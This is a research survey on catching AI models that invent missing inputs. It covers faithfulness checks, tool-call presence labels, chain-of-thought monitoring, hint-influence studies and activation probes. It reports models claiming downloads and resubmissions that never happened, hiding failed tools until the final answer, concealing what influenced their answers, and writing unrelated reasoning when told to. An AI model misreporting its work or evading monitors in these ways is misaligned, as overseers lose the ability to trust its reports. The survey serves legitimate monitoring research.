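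GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over the groups, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The best method of retrieving evidence from both the article and an outside source of knowledge raised it only to 0.50. Larger models were not reliably better. In 63.3% of the 30 GPT-4o errors the researchers examined, the model had accepted an addition as faithful to the article, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the addition was faithful.

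GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do better. But the error is serious when checking secondary analysis, because invented reviews are usually plausible. A judge asked whether buyers like how fast a kettle boils may answer yes from general knowledge. It is safer to ask the judge to quote the review that supports its answer, then have a program confirm that the quoted words are in the file.

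### Replies that never called the tool

Strong evidence doesn't help if the model never fetches it. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (Shanto and Ramanan, 2026) tested a chat interface to a server that produces zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs let someone verify a calculation without seeing the private data behind it, in this case clinical trial data. A user can ask the model to prove that their data was part of a statistical test, then check the job's status, download the proof and verify it.

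Across more than 6,000 runs, models invented an outcome without calling a tool in seven replies. Llama 3 8B reported five successful downloads that never happened. Mistral Small 3.2 twice claimed to have resubmitted a job, and once made up a job number.

Five of the seven passed the test for task completion, which looked for words such as "download" and "proof". The test for faithfulness compared replies with tool outputs, so it did not apply to replies with no tool output at all. Two presence checks did catch the inventions. One recorded whether the model had called the expected tool, and the other was a label that the server added to every reply, in these cases "Not backed by CoSMeTIC prover". (CoSMeTIC is the proof system.)

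All seven replies came from a setup in which the model could see the earlier conversation, including previous successes. Shanto and Ramanan therefore advise keeping conversation history out of such tasks. Seven replies from two models are thin evidence, but the advice fits the findings on how models continue patterns in their context.

The same labels failed in another part of the study. When the model left out the type of proof, a default setting sent status requests to the wrong server, which had no record of the job. In 252 cases the model stopped there and passed on the failure. Each reply still carried the label "Backed by CoSMeTIC prover", because the label recorded only that the model had called a tool. In 102 of these replies, the model wrongly reported that the job did not exist. A presence check therefore needs to record what the tool returned and whether the tool searched the right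 place.

An incomplete record can also make honest replies look false. The researchers' original faithfulness test compared each reply with only the first tool output and could not handle negation. In one setup, it scored Qwen3 32B at 83.8%. The researchers read all 47 flagged replies and found no unsupported claim of success. A corrected test that used every output gave the model 100%.

### Objections and replies

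A claim check will flag true statements that the model knows from training. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly names Canberra as a capital, but a checker reports the answer as unsupported because the supplied evidence does not mention it. Basu's results suggest this is common, since 71.2% of the claims with no support from a tool were correct.

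One reply is to label such claims as background knowledge and leave them in. If the kettle summary adds that limescale slows boiling, the reader can judge that remark separately. The objection is weaker for claims about what a source contains, because general knowledge about kettles can't reveal what four hundred particular customers wrote.

Developers who try only to reduce the number of flags may also end up with a useless model. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question gets a faithfulness score of 100%. Developers should therefore also measure how often the model answers correctly when the source contains the answer.

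Long outputs take a lot of work to check. Comparing 30 claims with each of 400 reviews takes 12,000 comparisons. A search can narrow this to a few likely reviews per claim, but it may miss the relevant one, and a claim such as "nobody mentioned the cord" requires checking them all. Developers can reduce the work by checking only the claims that matter most, such as the figures behind a recommendation. If the file is missing, one lookup is enough to reject an answer of any length.

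The most serious objection is that a file can arrive and still be useless. It might be empty, contain only the first ten reviews, or cover the wrong product. Checking only that a file arrived would miss all three problems. In the tests of failed tools, the model was most often dishonest when the tool reported success but returned a redacted or corrupted value.

More detailed checks catch some of these cases. Software can count the characters in a file, or compare the number of reviews with the number the sender exported. A scanned PDF often yields no text, and when this happens, the system in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* has the model read the pages as images. *EidosDoc* scores how relevant its three best passages are to the question, and in strict mode declines to answer if the average is below 0.4.

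*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that tests each tool result against properties it should have. If a stock quote comes back corrupted, the software attaches a warning to the result for the model, with the expected and observed values.

Somebody has to specify in advance what a good input looks like, and a wrong file can meet the specification. For example, a file of four hundred toaster reviews could have the right format and length but cover the wrong product. The model could summarise it accurately, every claim would match a real passage, and a signed receipt would confirm that the file arrived intact. The software would catch the mistake only if it also checked the product's name.

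## The case for monitoring the chain of thought

A reasoning model that receives the wrong file, or no file at all, may mention this in its chain of thought but not in its answer. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch the problem even when the answer looks fine. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper's roughly 40 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

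*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument. Today's models reason in ordinary language, and on hard enough tasks they can't succeed without writing their reasoning out, so the text shows what they are doing. Developers could lose the ability to monitor this reasoning by changing the rewards they use in training, or by building models that reason in numbers instead of words.

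The point about hard tasks doesn't help much when a file is missing, because inventing ten kettle reviews is easy enough for a model to do without written reasoning. The model may mention the missing file in its chain of thought, but the task doesn't require it to.

### OpenAI's deception monitor

OpenAI ran a chain-of-thought monitor on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

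If those estimates also held for real use, the monitor would flag 2,100 of every 100,000 responses from gpt-5-thinking, about 1,700 of them correctly, and miss about 320 other deceptive responses. But the internal set may have contained a larger share of deceptive conversations than real use does, and precision falls as deception gets rarer.

The monitor looked for every kind of deception, some of it minor, so the 2.1% also doesn't measure the rate of fabricated inputs. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required citations. In many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

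### How Guan and colleagues measure monitorability

To compare models, OpenAI and others use a set of tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. One model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what that model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
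- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** Researchers can reliably measure some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

Removing an attachment would be an intervention, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives fabricated answers as an example of what intervention tests can reveal. The Beam researchers collected 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without it. A model's answers vary by chance, so some prompts will seem to show an effect when there is none. The researchers therefore used one set of responses to choose the prompts and another to score the monitor. Using the same set for both would have favoured effects that chance had exaggerated.

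The usual score is called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is a simple product:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of sound answers that the monitor passes. A monitor that catches 80% of fabrications and passes 90% of sound answers scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

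The score doesn't depend on how rare fabrications are. The detector in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would score 0.855. But if one request in 200 lacked its input, only about 8% of the detector's flags would be correct.

### Results for 2026 models

In these tests, monitors that can read the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors that see only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI found this for GPT-5 and later models, which is good evidence that reasoning often contains information that the answer lacks. GPT-5 was also more monitorable than o3 on average.

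Recent results are less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was about as monitorable from its chain of thought as GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less monitorable than Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought. These often leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and some are empty or nearly empty.

The name of one test, "Health Queries: Missing Evidence", suggests that it is close to the problem of missing inputs. Astra scored worse than Sol on it overall, but the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI excluded empty chains of thought and compared those of similar length. So a monitor can apparently learn about as much from Astra's reasoning as from Sol's when Astra writes it out, but Astra writes less of it.

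A related test, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", examines whether a patient's own view of the diagnosis influences the model. Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was long. The patient's view shifted its answers, but in its reasoning it presented the conclusion as an independent judgement. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's view more often than Sol's did, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed this evidence.

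When OpenAI gave Sol and Astra tasks that normally need web search but made the search tool unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. A developer who switches from Sol to Astra may therefore see fewer invented search results but find it harder to catch the remaining ones from the reasoning.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma, about as easy to monitor as ordinary Gemma, although its chains of thought were shorter in every test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests and on one other test.

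Models are also getting better at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the history question it had to answer. Its visible reasoning described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and did not show how it reached its answer, which was correct.

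A model that invents kettle reviews hasn't been told to hide anything, so this ability may not matter much when a file is missing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this ability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between the two depended on the instruction and the test.

### Which invented files a monitor can catch

Suppose the kettle model reports "70% of the reviews are positive" on three occasions, each time with no file and each time after different reasoning. These chains of thought are invented:

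| How the model treats the missing file | Chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Notes that it is missing, then hides this in the answer | "I don't see any reviews here. I should tell the user that before I give a rough figure." |
| Notes that it is missing, then assumes its contents | "There's no attachment. Kettle buyers usually like the speed and complain about the lid, so I'll go with seven favourable reviews out of ten." |
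| Never notes that it is missing | "The file has ten reviews. Seven are favourable and three complain about the lid, so that's 70%." |

A monitor is most likely to catch the fabrication when the model writes in its reasoning that it will assume the file's contents, because the reasoning then shows both that the file is missing and that the model plans to invent what it contains. OpenAI saw something similar in a test called "Flaky Tools", where GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the requested changes. This made the false report easy to detect. The monitor should still read the answer before raising an alarm, because the model hasn't deceived anyone if it tells the employee that its figures are assumptions.

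A monitor needs to see the final response even more when the model notices that a file is missing and then hides that fact. Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on Flaky Tools, mainly because the monitor caught fewer of its false reports. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable. It often treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds or planned to be open about it. It presented unverified work as complete only in the final response, which a monitor limited to the chain of thought could not see.

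A monitor that reads both the chain of thought and the answer can compare them. In Claude Opus 5's cube puzzle, for example, the deception is clearest when the monitor compares the model's private admission with its claim to have inspected the picture. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the inputs, the reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs.

If the model never notes that the file is missing, a monitor reading its reasoning has nothing to catch. Asadi and colleagues found that models' reasoning about absent images looks like ordinary image analysis. Comparing the reasoning with the answer wouldn't help either, because both describe the same ten reviews. The response might not even count as deceptive under OpenAI's definition, since it accurately represents the model's reasoning.

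A monitor that also receives the model's inputs might notice that they contain no reviews, but ordinary code can check for this faster and more reliably. The monitor is also a language model, so the words "the attached customer reviews" might mislead it as they misled the first model.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives three reasons monitoring can fail. The reasoning may lack the necessary information, it may state it unclearly, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. A better monitor can fix misjudgements and may learn to read unclear reasoning, but it cannot recover a fact the model never wrote down. The paper also reports a training method that made models more monitorable in several settings, though it leaves open how well the gains survive further training. Such training might get a model to write down more of what it notices, but it would not necessarily make the model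 notice that a file is missing.

None of these tests measured how often models invent a file after each kind of reasoning, so the share of fabricated inputs that a monitor could catch is unknown.

### Hints that appear only in the reasoning

Research on misleading hints gives indirect evidence of how often a model's reasoning includes information that its answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. A hint might say that a professor favoured the option, or present it as leaked information. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the hinted option. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

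| Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, and in 63% of those the answer left it out. A monitor that searched only the answers would have found 33% of the cases, compared with 88% for one that searched the reasoning. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so one model's figure is little help in predicting another's.

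Where models mentioned the hint also depended on its type. When they followed the professor's hint, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When they followed a hint based on an earlier answer, they mentioned it in the reasoning but not the answer 72.2% of the time.

The word search makes these figures rough. Some of the 9,222 mentions may have nothing to do with the hint, because search words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" are common in ordinary reasoning and a chain of thought often runs to thousands of tokens. A model can also choose the suggested option through its own mistake, in which case there is no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

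Even a better search would leave room for disagreement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to chains of thought, and the choice of classifier alone shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that the absence of hint words does not prove reasoning is unfaithful. So some of the 11.8% of cases with no mention anywhere may not involve hidden influence.

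Young's results support reading the reasoning as well as the answer, but they apply to missing files only by inference. Models may well remark on missing files less often than on hints, because a hint is text the model can mention and a lost attachment leaves no text behind.

### Asking a model what shaped its answer

Someone without access to the reasoning might ask the model where its answer came from. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well this works by inserting thoughts into models' reasoning. They used 50 requests for lists in which the models almost always included a particular item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

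The researchers then inserted a reason to leave that item out at the start of the model's reasoning. An "extreme" reason was hatred of humans, and a "plausible" one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model continued from this text as if it had written it. Afterwards they asked why Einstein wasn't on the list, and counted an answer as disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own. They collected 100 responses per model to each request in each condition, for a total of 45,000.

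| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted thoughts changed most of the lists, so the reasoning clearly affected the output. This supports monitoring, because a monitor reading those chains of thought would have seen the real cause, whereas the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

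The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers apparently asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses with an inserted thought, including those in which the model had listed the item anyway. That would affect DeepSeek-R1's rate most. Inserted thoughts are also artificial, and none of the requests involved a missing input. Still, the results give little reason to trust a model's claim to have read the kettle company's reviews. ChatGPT gave Schwartz a similar assurance when he asked whether Varghese was a real case.

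### Reports about missing inputs

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, come closer to the problem of missing files. They tested whether models that accept text and images can tell when they need an input they don't have. In one task, the model had to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The test had three steps:

1. The researchers gave the model only the summary, or only the poster, and asked for an answer.
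2. In the same response, the model reported whether its material was sufficient and what it would answer if it also had the other input.
3. The researchers supplied both inputs in a separate run and checked whether the answer changed.

Researchers ran ten models on four tasks, withholding one of each task's two inputs at a time, which gave 80 combinations. In 78 of them, supplying the missing input changed answers more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, it changed no answers. The median share of answers that changed was 70.1% for film genres and 34.4%, 28.7% and 7.4% for the other tasks. The median predicted rate was never above 9.6%. Models rarely said their material was insufficient, but when they did, they were often right.

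Part of the gap came from a remark in the prompt that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this remark for two models raised the median predicted rate for film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 combinations.

The models also misjudged inputs they did have. In 48.8% of cases in the film task, they reported that the summary alone would have led to the same answer but the poster alone would not. When the researchers tested each input separately, this was true in only 25.5% of cases.

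These results suggest that a model often won't flag a gap in its material, so a monitor that depends on such flags would often miss the gap. But most of the prompts did not mention the withheld input, whereas the kettle company's request refers to an attachment, which gives a model a better chance of noticing that something is missing. The researchers also switched reasoning off in the main runs, so those runs tested the models' reports, not their chains of thought. When they repeated the test with reasoning switched on for two models, they found the same pattern.

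### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Monitoring gets harder if a model's written steps don't lead to its answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with artificial maths problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on correct worked solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23.

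On familiar problems, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest ones, the model answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions used the wrong quantity, though their form and arithmetic were correct.

In one of the paper's examples, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the model has to include the salivary glands. If it uses the number of manatees instead, the total is still right because both numbers are 21. A monitor that checked only the arithmetic would miss this error, just as it would pass the 70% figure in the kettle example.

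In another experiment, the researchers trained models on problems paired with worked solutions to other problems. These models still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, mostly the short ones, although none of their written solutions was valid. On harder problems they did little better than always answering zero.

The results show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning above it is sound, especially on unfamiliar problems. However, the researchers don't claim to have measured faithfulness, and a model might internally compute an answer correctly while writing nonsense. The results also come from tiny models and mathematics, so their relevance to large models with missing files is an inference.

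### Problems with measuring faithfulness

A common way to measure faithfulness is to remove one step of the reasoning at a time and see how much the model's answer depends on it. One version of the score is

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except step i)|

where T is the number of steps and P is the probability of the model's answer, a. The idea is that if removing steps changes nothing, the reasoning was probably decoration.

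*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this score with human judgements of whether reasoning was faithful. On 633 chains of thought from two open models, the score's AUC was 0.349. This is worse than chance, so annotators were more likely to judge reasoning unfaithful if it had a higher score. The paper suggests that a model that has solved a problem can work around a missing step, while a made-up justification may fail without it.

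According to Angdembay and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also found that related metrics performed below chance. That study, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, compared the metrics with cases in which the researchers had built in the correct verdict. Agreement between the two approaches matters because human annotators can't see what happened inside the model. According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), no gold metric exists when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown.

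GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, did better, with an AUC of 0.782 on the full set of 1,303 labelled chains of thought from four models. Its AUC was 0.830 when the chain of thought led to a correct answer but only 0.679 when the answer was wrong, and wrong answers accompanied 69% of the unfaithful reasoning. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a current one might do better.

These were exam-style questions, and none involved a missing file. The results are a reason not to treat a faithfulness score as general proof that a model's reasoning is safe to rely on, but they don't show how well a monitor would spot an explicit remark such as "there's no attachment". That remark can be useful even if the rest of the reasoning is a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

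### Faithful reasoning about a false premise

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not show whether the reasoning is true. Suppose the kettle company's file does arrive, and most of its four hundred reviews complain about the power cord. The model writes that most reviewers dislike the cord, which is true. If it based this on general knowledge about kettles and ignored the file, its reasoning is true but unfaithful.

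With no file, the reverse can happen, because the model can faithfully report how it counted reviews that it made up.

More faithful reasoning would help when the model knows that the file is missing and conceals it, because the chain of thought would be more likely to mention the missing file. It would not help when the model treats the invented reviews as real, because the chain of thought would then look even more like an honest analysis of a real file.

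## The case for reading the model's internal activations

Chain-of-thought monitoring fails when a model writes about invented reviews exactly as it would about real ones. Researchers who favour probes hope that the model's activations still differ between the two cases, because only a summary of a real file can draw on the file's tokens.

Models may also be putting less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason to improve methods that inspect activations directly.

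### How a linear probe works

Building the simplest kind of probe takes four steps:

1. Collect outputs from a model and label each one 1 if it is invented and 0 if it is grounded.
2. Run the model over each output and record its activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers for every token, and researchers often average these lists over the whole answer to get a single list, h.
3. Choose a weight for each number in h (the weights form a list, w) and one extra number, b, called the bias, so that invented outputs score high and grounded ones score low.
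4. Use the same w and b to score new outputs.

The score is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, a program searches for the w and b that minimise the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is the label. This penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

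Suppose h has only three numbers, and fitting gives w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. These activations are made up:

| Summary | h | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a real review file | (0.2, 1.0, 0.4) | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Based on invented reviews | (1.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 1.7 | 0.85 |

For the invented summary, the sum is 2 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags that summary and passes the other.

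In practice h is much longer. Llama 2 7B, for example, produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. If h has more numbers than there are training examples, some choice of w will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe therefore has to be tested on new examples, and even those results can mislead. The probe might have learned to recognise an answer's topic or length, if invented answers happen to differ from grounded ones in those respects.

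Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. The kettle company could run one on an open-weight model, but not on a model it reaches through an ordinary API.

### Probes for ignored images

*Mirage Probes*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, comes closest to studying the problem of missing inputs. However, its probes test whether a model is ignoring an image it was given, not whether the image is missing.

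The researchers labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer with and without the image, in similar words. They labelled it as non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said the image was missing or declined to answer. They set aside cases where the model invented an answer without the image and gave a different one with it, because the image might or might not have informed the new answer. The mirage-like label is wrong if a model guesses "yes" without an X-ray, then reads the X-ray properly and answers "yes" again.

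To stop the probes from relying on topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. A small rewording sometimes changed whether the model noticed that the image was missing. When the five versions of a question drew both kinds of response, the researchers paired one of each, so the two responses in a pair concern the same image and almost the same question.

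They ran this on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They dropped a third, GLM-4.6-flash, because it produced too few non-mirage responses to train on.

Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The probes detected a signal in the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the combined attention outputs and individual attention heads. They detected none in the vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, or in the component that passes those numbers to the language model.

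A probe could also be detecting differences in wording. To test this, the researchers trained a text-only baseline, which learns which words and two-word phrases are more common in each kind of response. This table shows the accuracy of probes trained on residual stream activations from the pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and benchmark | Text-only baseline | Linear probe | Difference probe |
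|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The linear probe beats the text-only baseline in every row, but by only 1 to 13 percentage points. *Mirage Probes* says the probe beats it for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but the paper's own results include an exception. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, the probe on Ovis's MLP outputs scored 63.3% and did not beat the baseline. That combination had only 18 training examples, so neither the probe's score nor the baseline's is very reliable.

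The difference probe does much better. Its input is the activations with the image minus the activations without it, which shows how much the image changed the model's internal state. Some of its accuracy may come from how the labels were made, since they also come from comparing runs with and without the image. The method also needs an image to remove, so it would not work if the image had never arrived.

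When the researchers trained on all the labelled responses rather than the pairs, the text-only baseline beat the linear probe on the residual stream, by 75.7% to 71.4% for Ovis and 72.8% to 59.0% for Qwen. The attention results are probably too high, because the researchers tried every attention head and reported whichever did best on the test examples.

The study is reasonable evidence that activations carry some information about ignored images that simple word patterns do not, but the linear probes are far too weak to use on their own.

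### One kind of mirage or two

*Mirage Probes* also argues that mirages come from two different failures. In a "textual bias" mirage, the question's wording suggests the answer and the model ignores the image. In a "spurious image" mirage, the wording is not enough to suggest the answer, and the model's internal state resembles the state a particular picture would produce. Removing questions that give away their answers might fix textual bias, but it would not prevent spurious image mirages.

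The probes did best on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions behind mirage-like responses as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. If nearly all the VQA-RAD mirages are spurious images while the other benchmarks mix both types, a single probe should work better on VQA-RAD.

The researchers also measured how much the question alone helps the model:

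PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

Ovis's Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so seeing the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely (assuming natural logarithms). It averaged 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where seeing the question made the correct answer less likely.

This result fits the theory, but there are simpler explanations. VQA-RAD has many short yes/no questions, while the other two benchmarks are multiple-choice, and that difference alone could make VQA-RAD's activations easier to separate. A more direct test did not support the theory. If mixing two types of mirage confuses a probe, training it only on questions that need the image, or only on those that do not, should improve its accuracy, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61% in both cases. The researchers reply that a model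 may not need the image for a question that seems to a human to require it. They call the two-failure account a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that the study tried no intervention. They offer a single explanation that covers both types. Image models normally train on questions with the right image attached, so training never penalises them for answering without one. A model that ignores images altogether may lose little in training:

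loss when ignoring the image − lowest possible loss = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A beyond what the question Q already provides. It is small when the answers are easy to predict from the questions alone.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained models to decline questions when the image was blank or wrong. They paired each question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same field. The trained models also declined some questions that had the correct image, and one model declined 3.5% to 25% of these, depending on the random seed.

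The training reduced mirages in all ten subject areas tested. Seeing the image had barely improved other models' accuracy in some of these areas, but had raised it by up to 77 percentage points in others. So a developer may be able to reduce mirages without first identifying their type, although the study did not sort them into types.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

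In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. They found a "can't answer" pathway that is active by default and makes the model decline. When a name is familiar, other features suppress this pathway and the model answers. For example, it named the sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess. On this account, a model may invent facts when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has little other information about the person.

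*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found something similar using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many directions that are easier to interpret. Some directions indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Strengthening or weakening them could make a model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about ones it didn't.

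These directions came from a base model, before its chat training, yet they also affected when the chat version refused. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing mechanism. The directions also interfered with attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the position where the model produces its answer.

Both studies tested names, not missing documents. A similar mechanism might exist for files, where the model's default response is "I see no attachment" unless words like "the attached customer reviews" suppress it. This would fit the finding by Asadi and colleagues that mentioning an attachment makes models invent images more often. To test it, researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates invented summaries from honest refusals when no file is present, then check whether changing the activations along that direction turns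 one response into the other.

### Training probes without human labels

Labelling thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used automatic labels instead. Such labels are "weak" because some are wrong, but a program can produce them in bulk.

Llama 2 7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions couldn't be answered from the passage, and the correct response was to say so. The researchers labelled each response in two ways. The first method checked whether the response contained a known correct answer or something similar in meaning, and accepted phrases such as "not stated" for unanswerable questions. The second used another model, Mistral 7B, to judge whether the passage supported the response. The researchers trained the probes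 on Mistral's labels.

On 5,000 held-out responses, a simple probe that averaged the activations over all layers and tokens had an AUC of 0.74. The best of five designs, a small transformer that looked for patterns within and across layers, reached 0.86. Generating a response took about 4.3 seconds, and the probes added less than 7 milliseconds.

Mistral also labelled the test responses, so the AUC of 0.86 measures agreement with Mistral's labels. Learning Mistral's mistakes would raise a probe's score.

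The probe may also have learned from wording. A response that says "not stated" is usually an abstention, and the probe could detect those words from their activations. The researchers compared their probes with methods that measure how similar a response is to the correct answer, but they did not train a text-only baseline like the one in *Mirage Probes*. The reported AUC combines answerable and unanswerable questions, so it does not show how well the probe detects answers invented to fill a gap in the passage.

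### Reading one model's text with another model

If a model's activations contain private information about what it made up, reading them should be the best way to detect hallucinations in its text. Gupta and Buscaldi tested this in October 2026 in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. They trained classifiers to label each token as not hallucinated, the start of a hallucination, or the continuation of one. The classifiers read activations from either the model that wrote the text or a different model reading it.

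Few tokens start a hallucination, so Gupta and Buscaldi mainly used PR-AUC, which averages a detector's precision across levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of tokens that start a hallucination. On text by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, guessing scored 0.024, a classifier using SmolLM2's own activations scored 0.362, and one using activations from Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, scored 0.471.

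Gemma 2 may simply be the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also had the small SmolLM2 read text by the larger Mistral 7B. They tried five kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Mistral's own activations | SmolLM2's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Reads the sequence | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Reads the sequence and enforces a valid order of labels | 0.172 | 0.227 |
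| The same, with attention added | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Based on the language model BERT | 0.043 | 0.079 |

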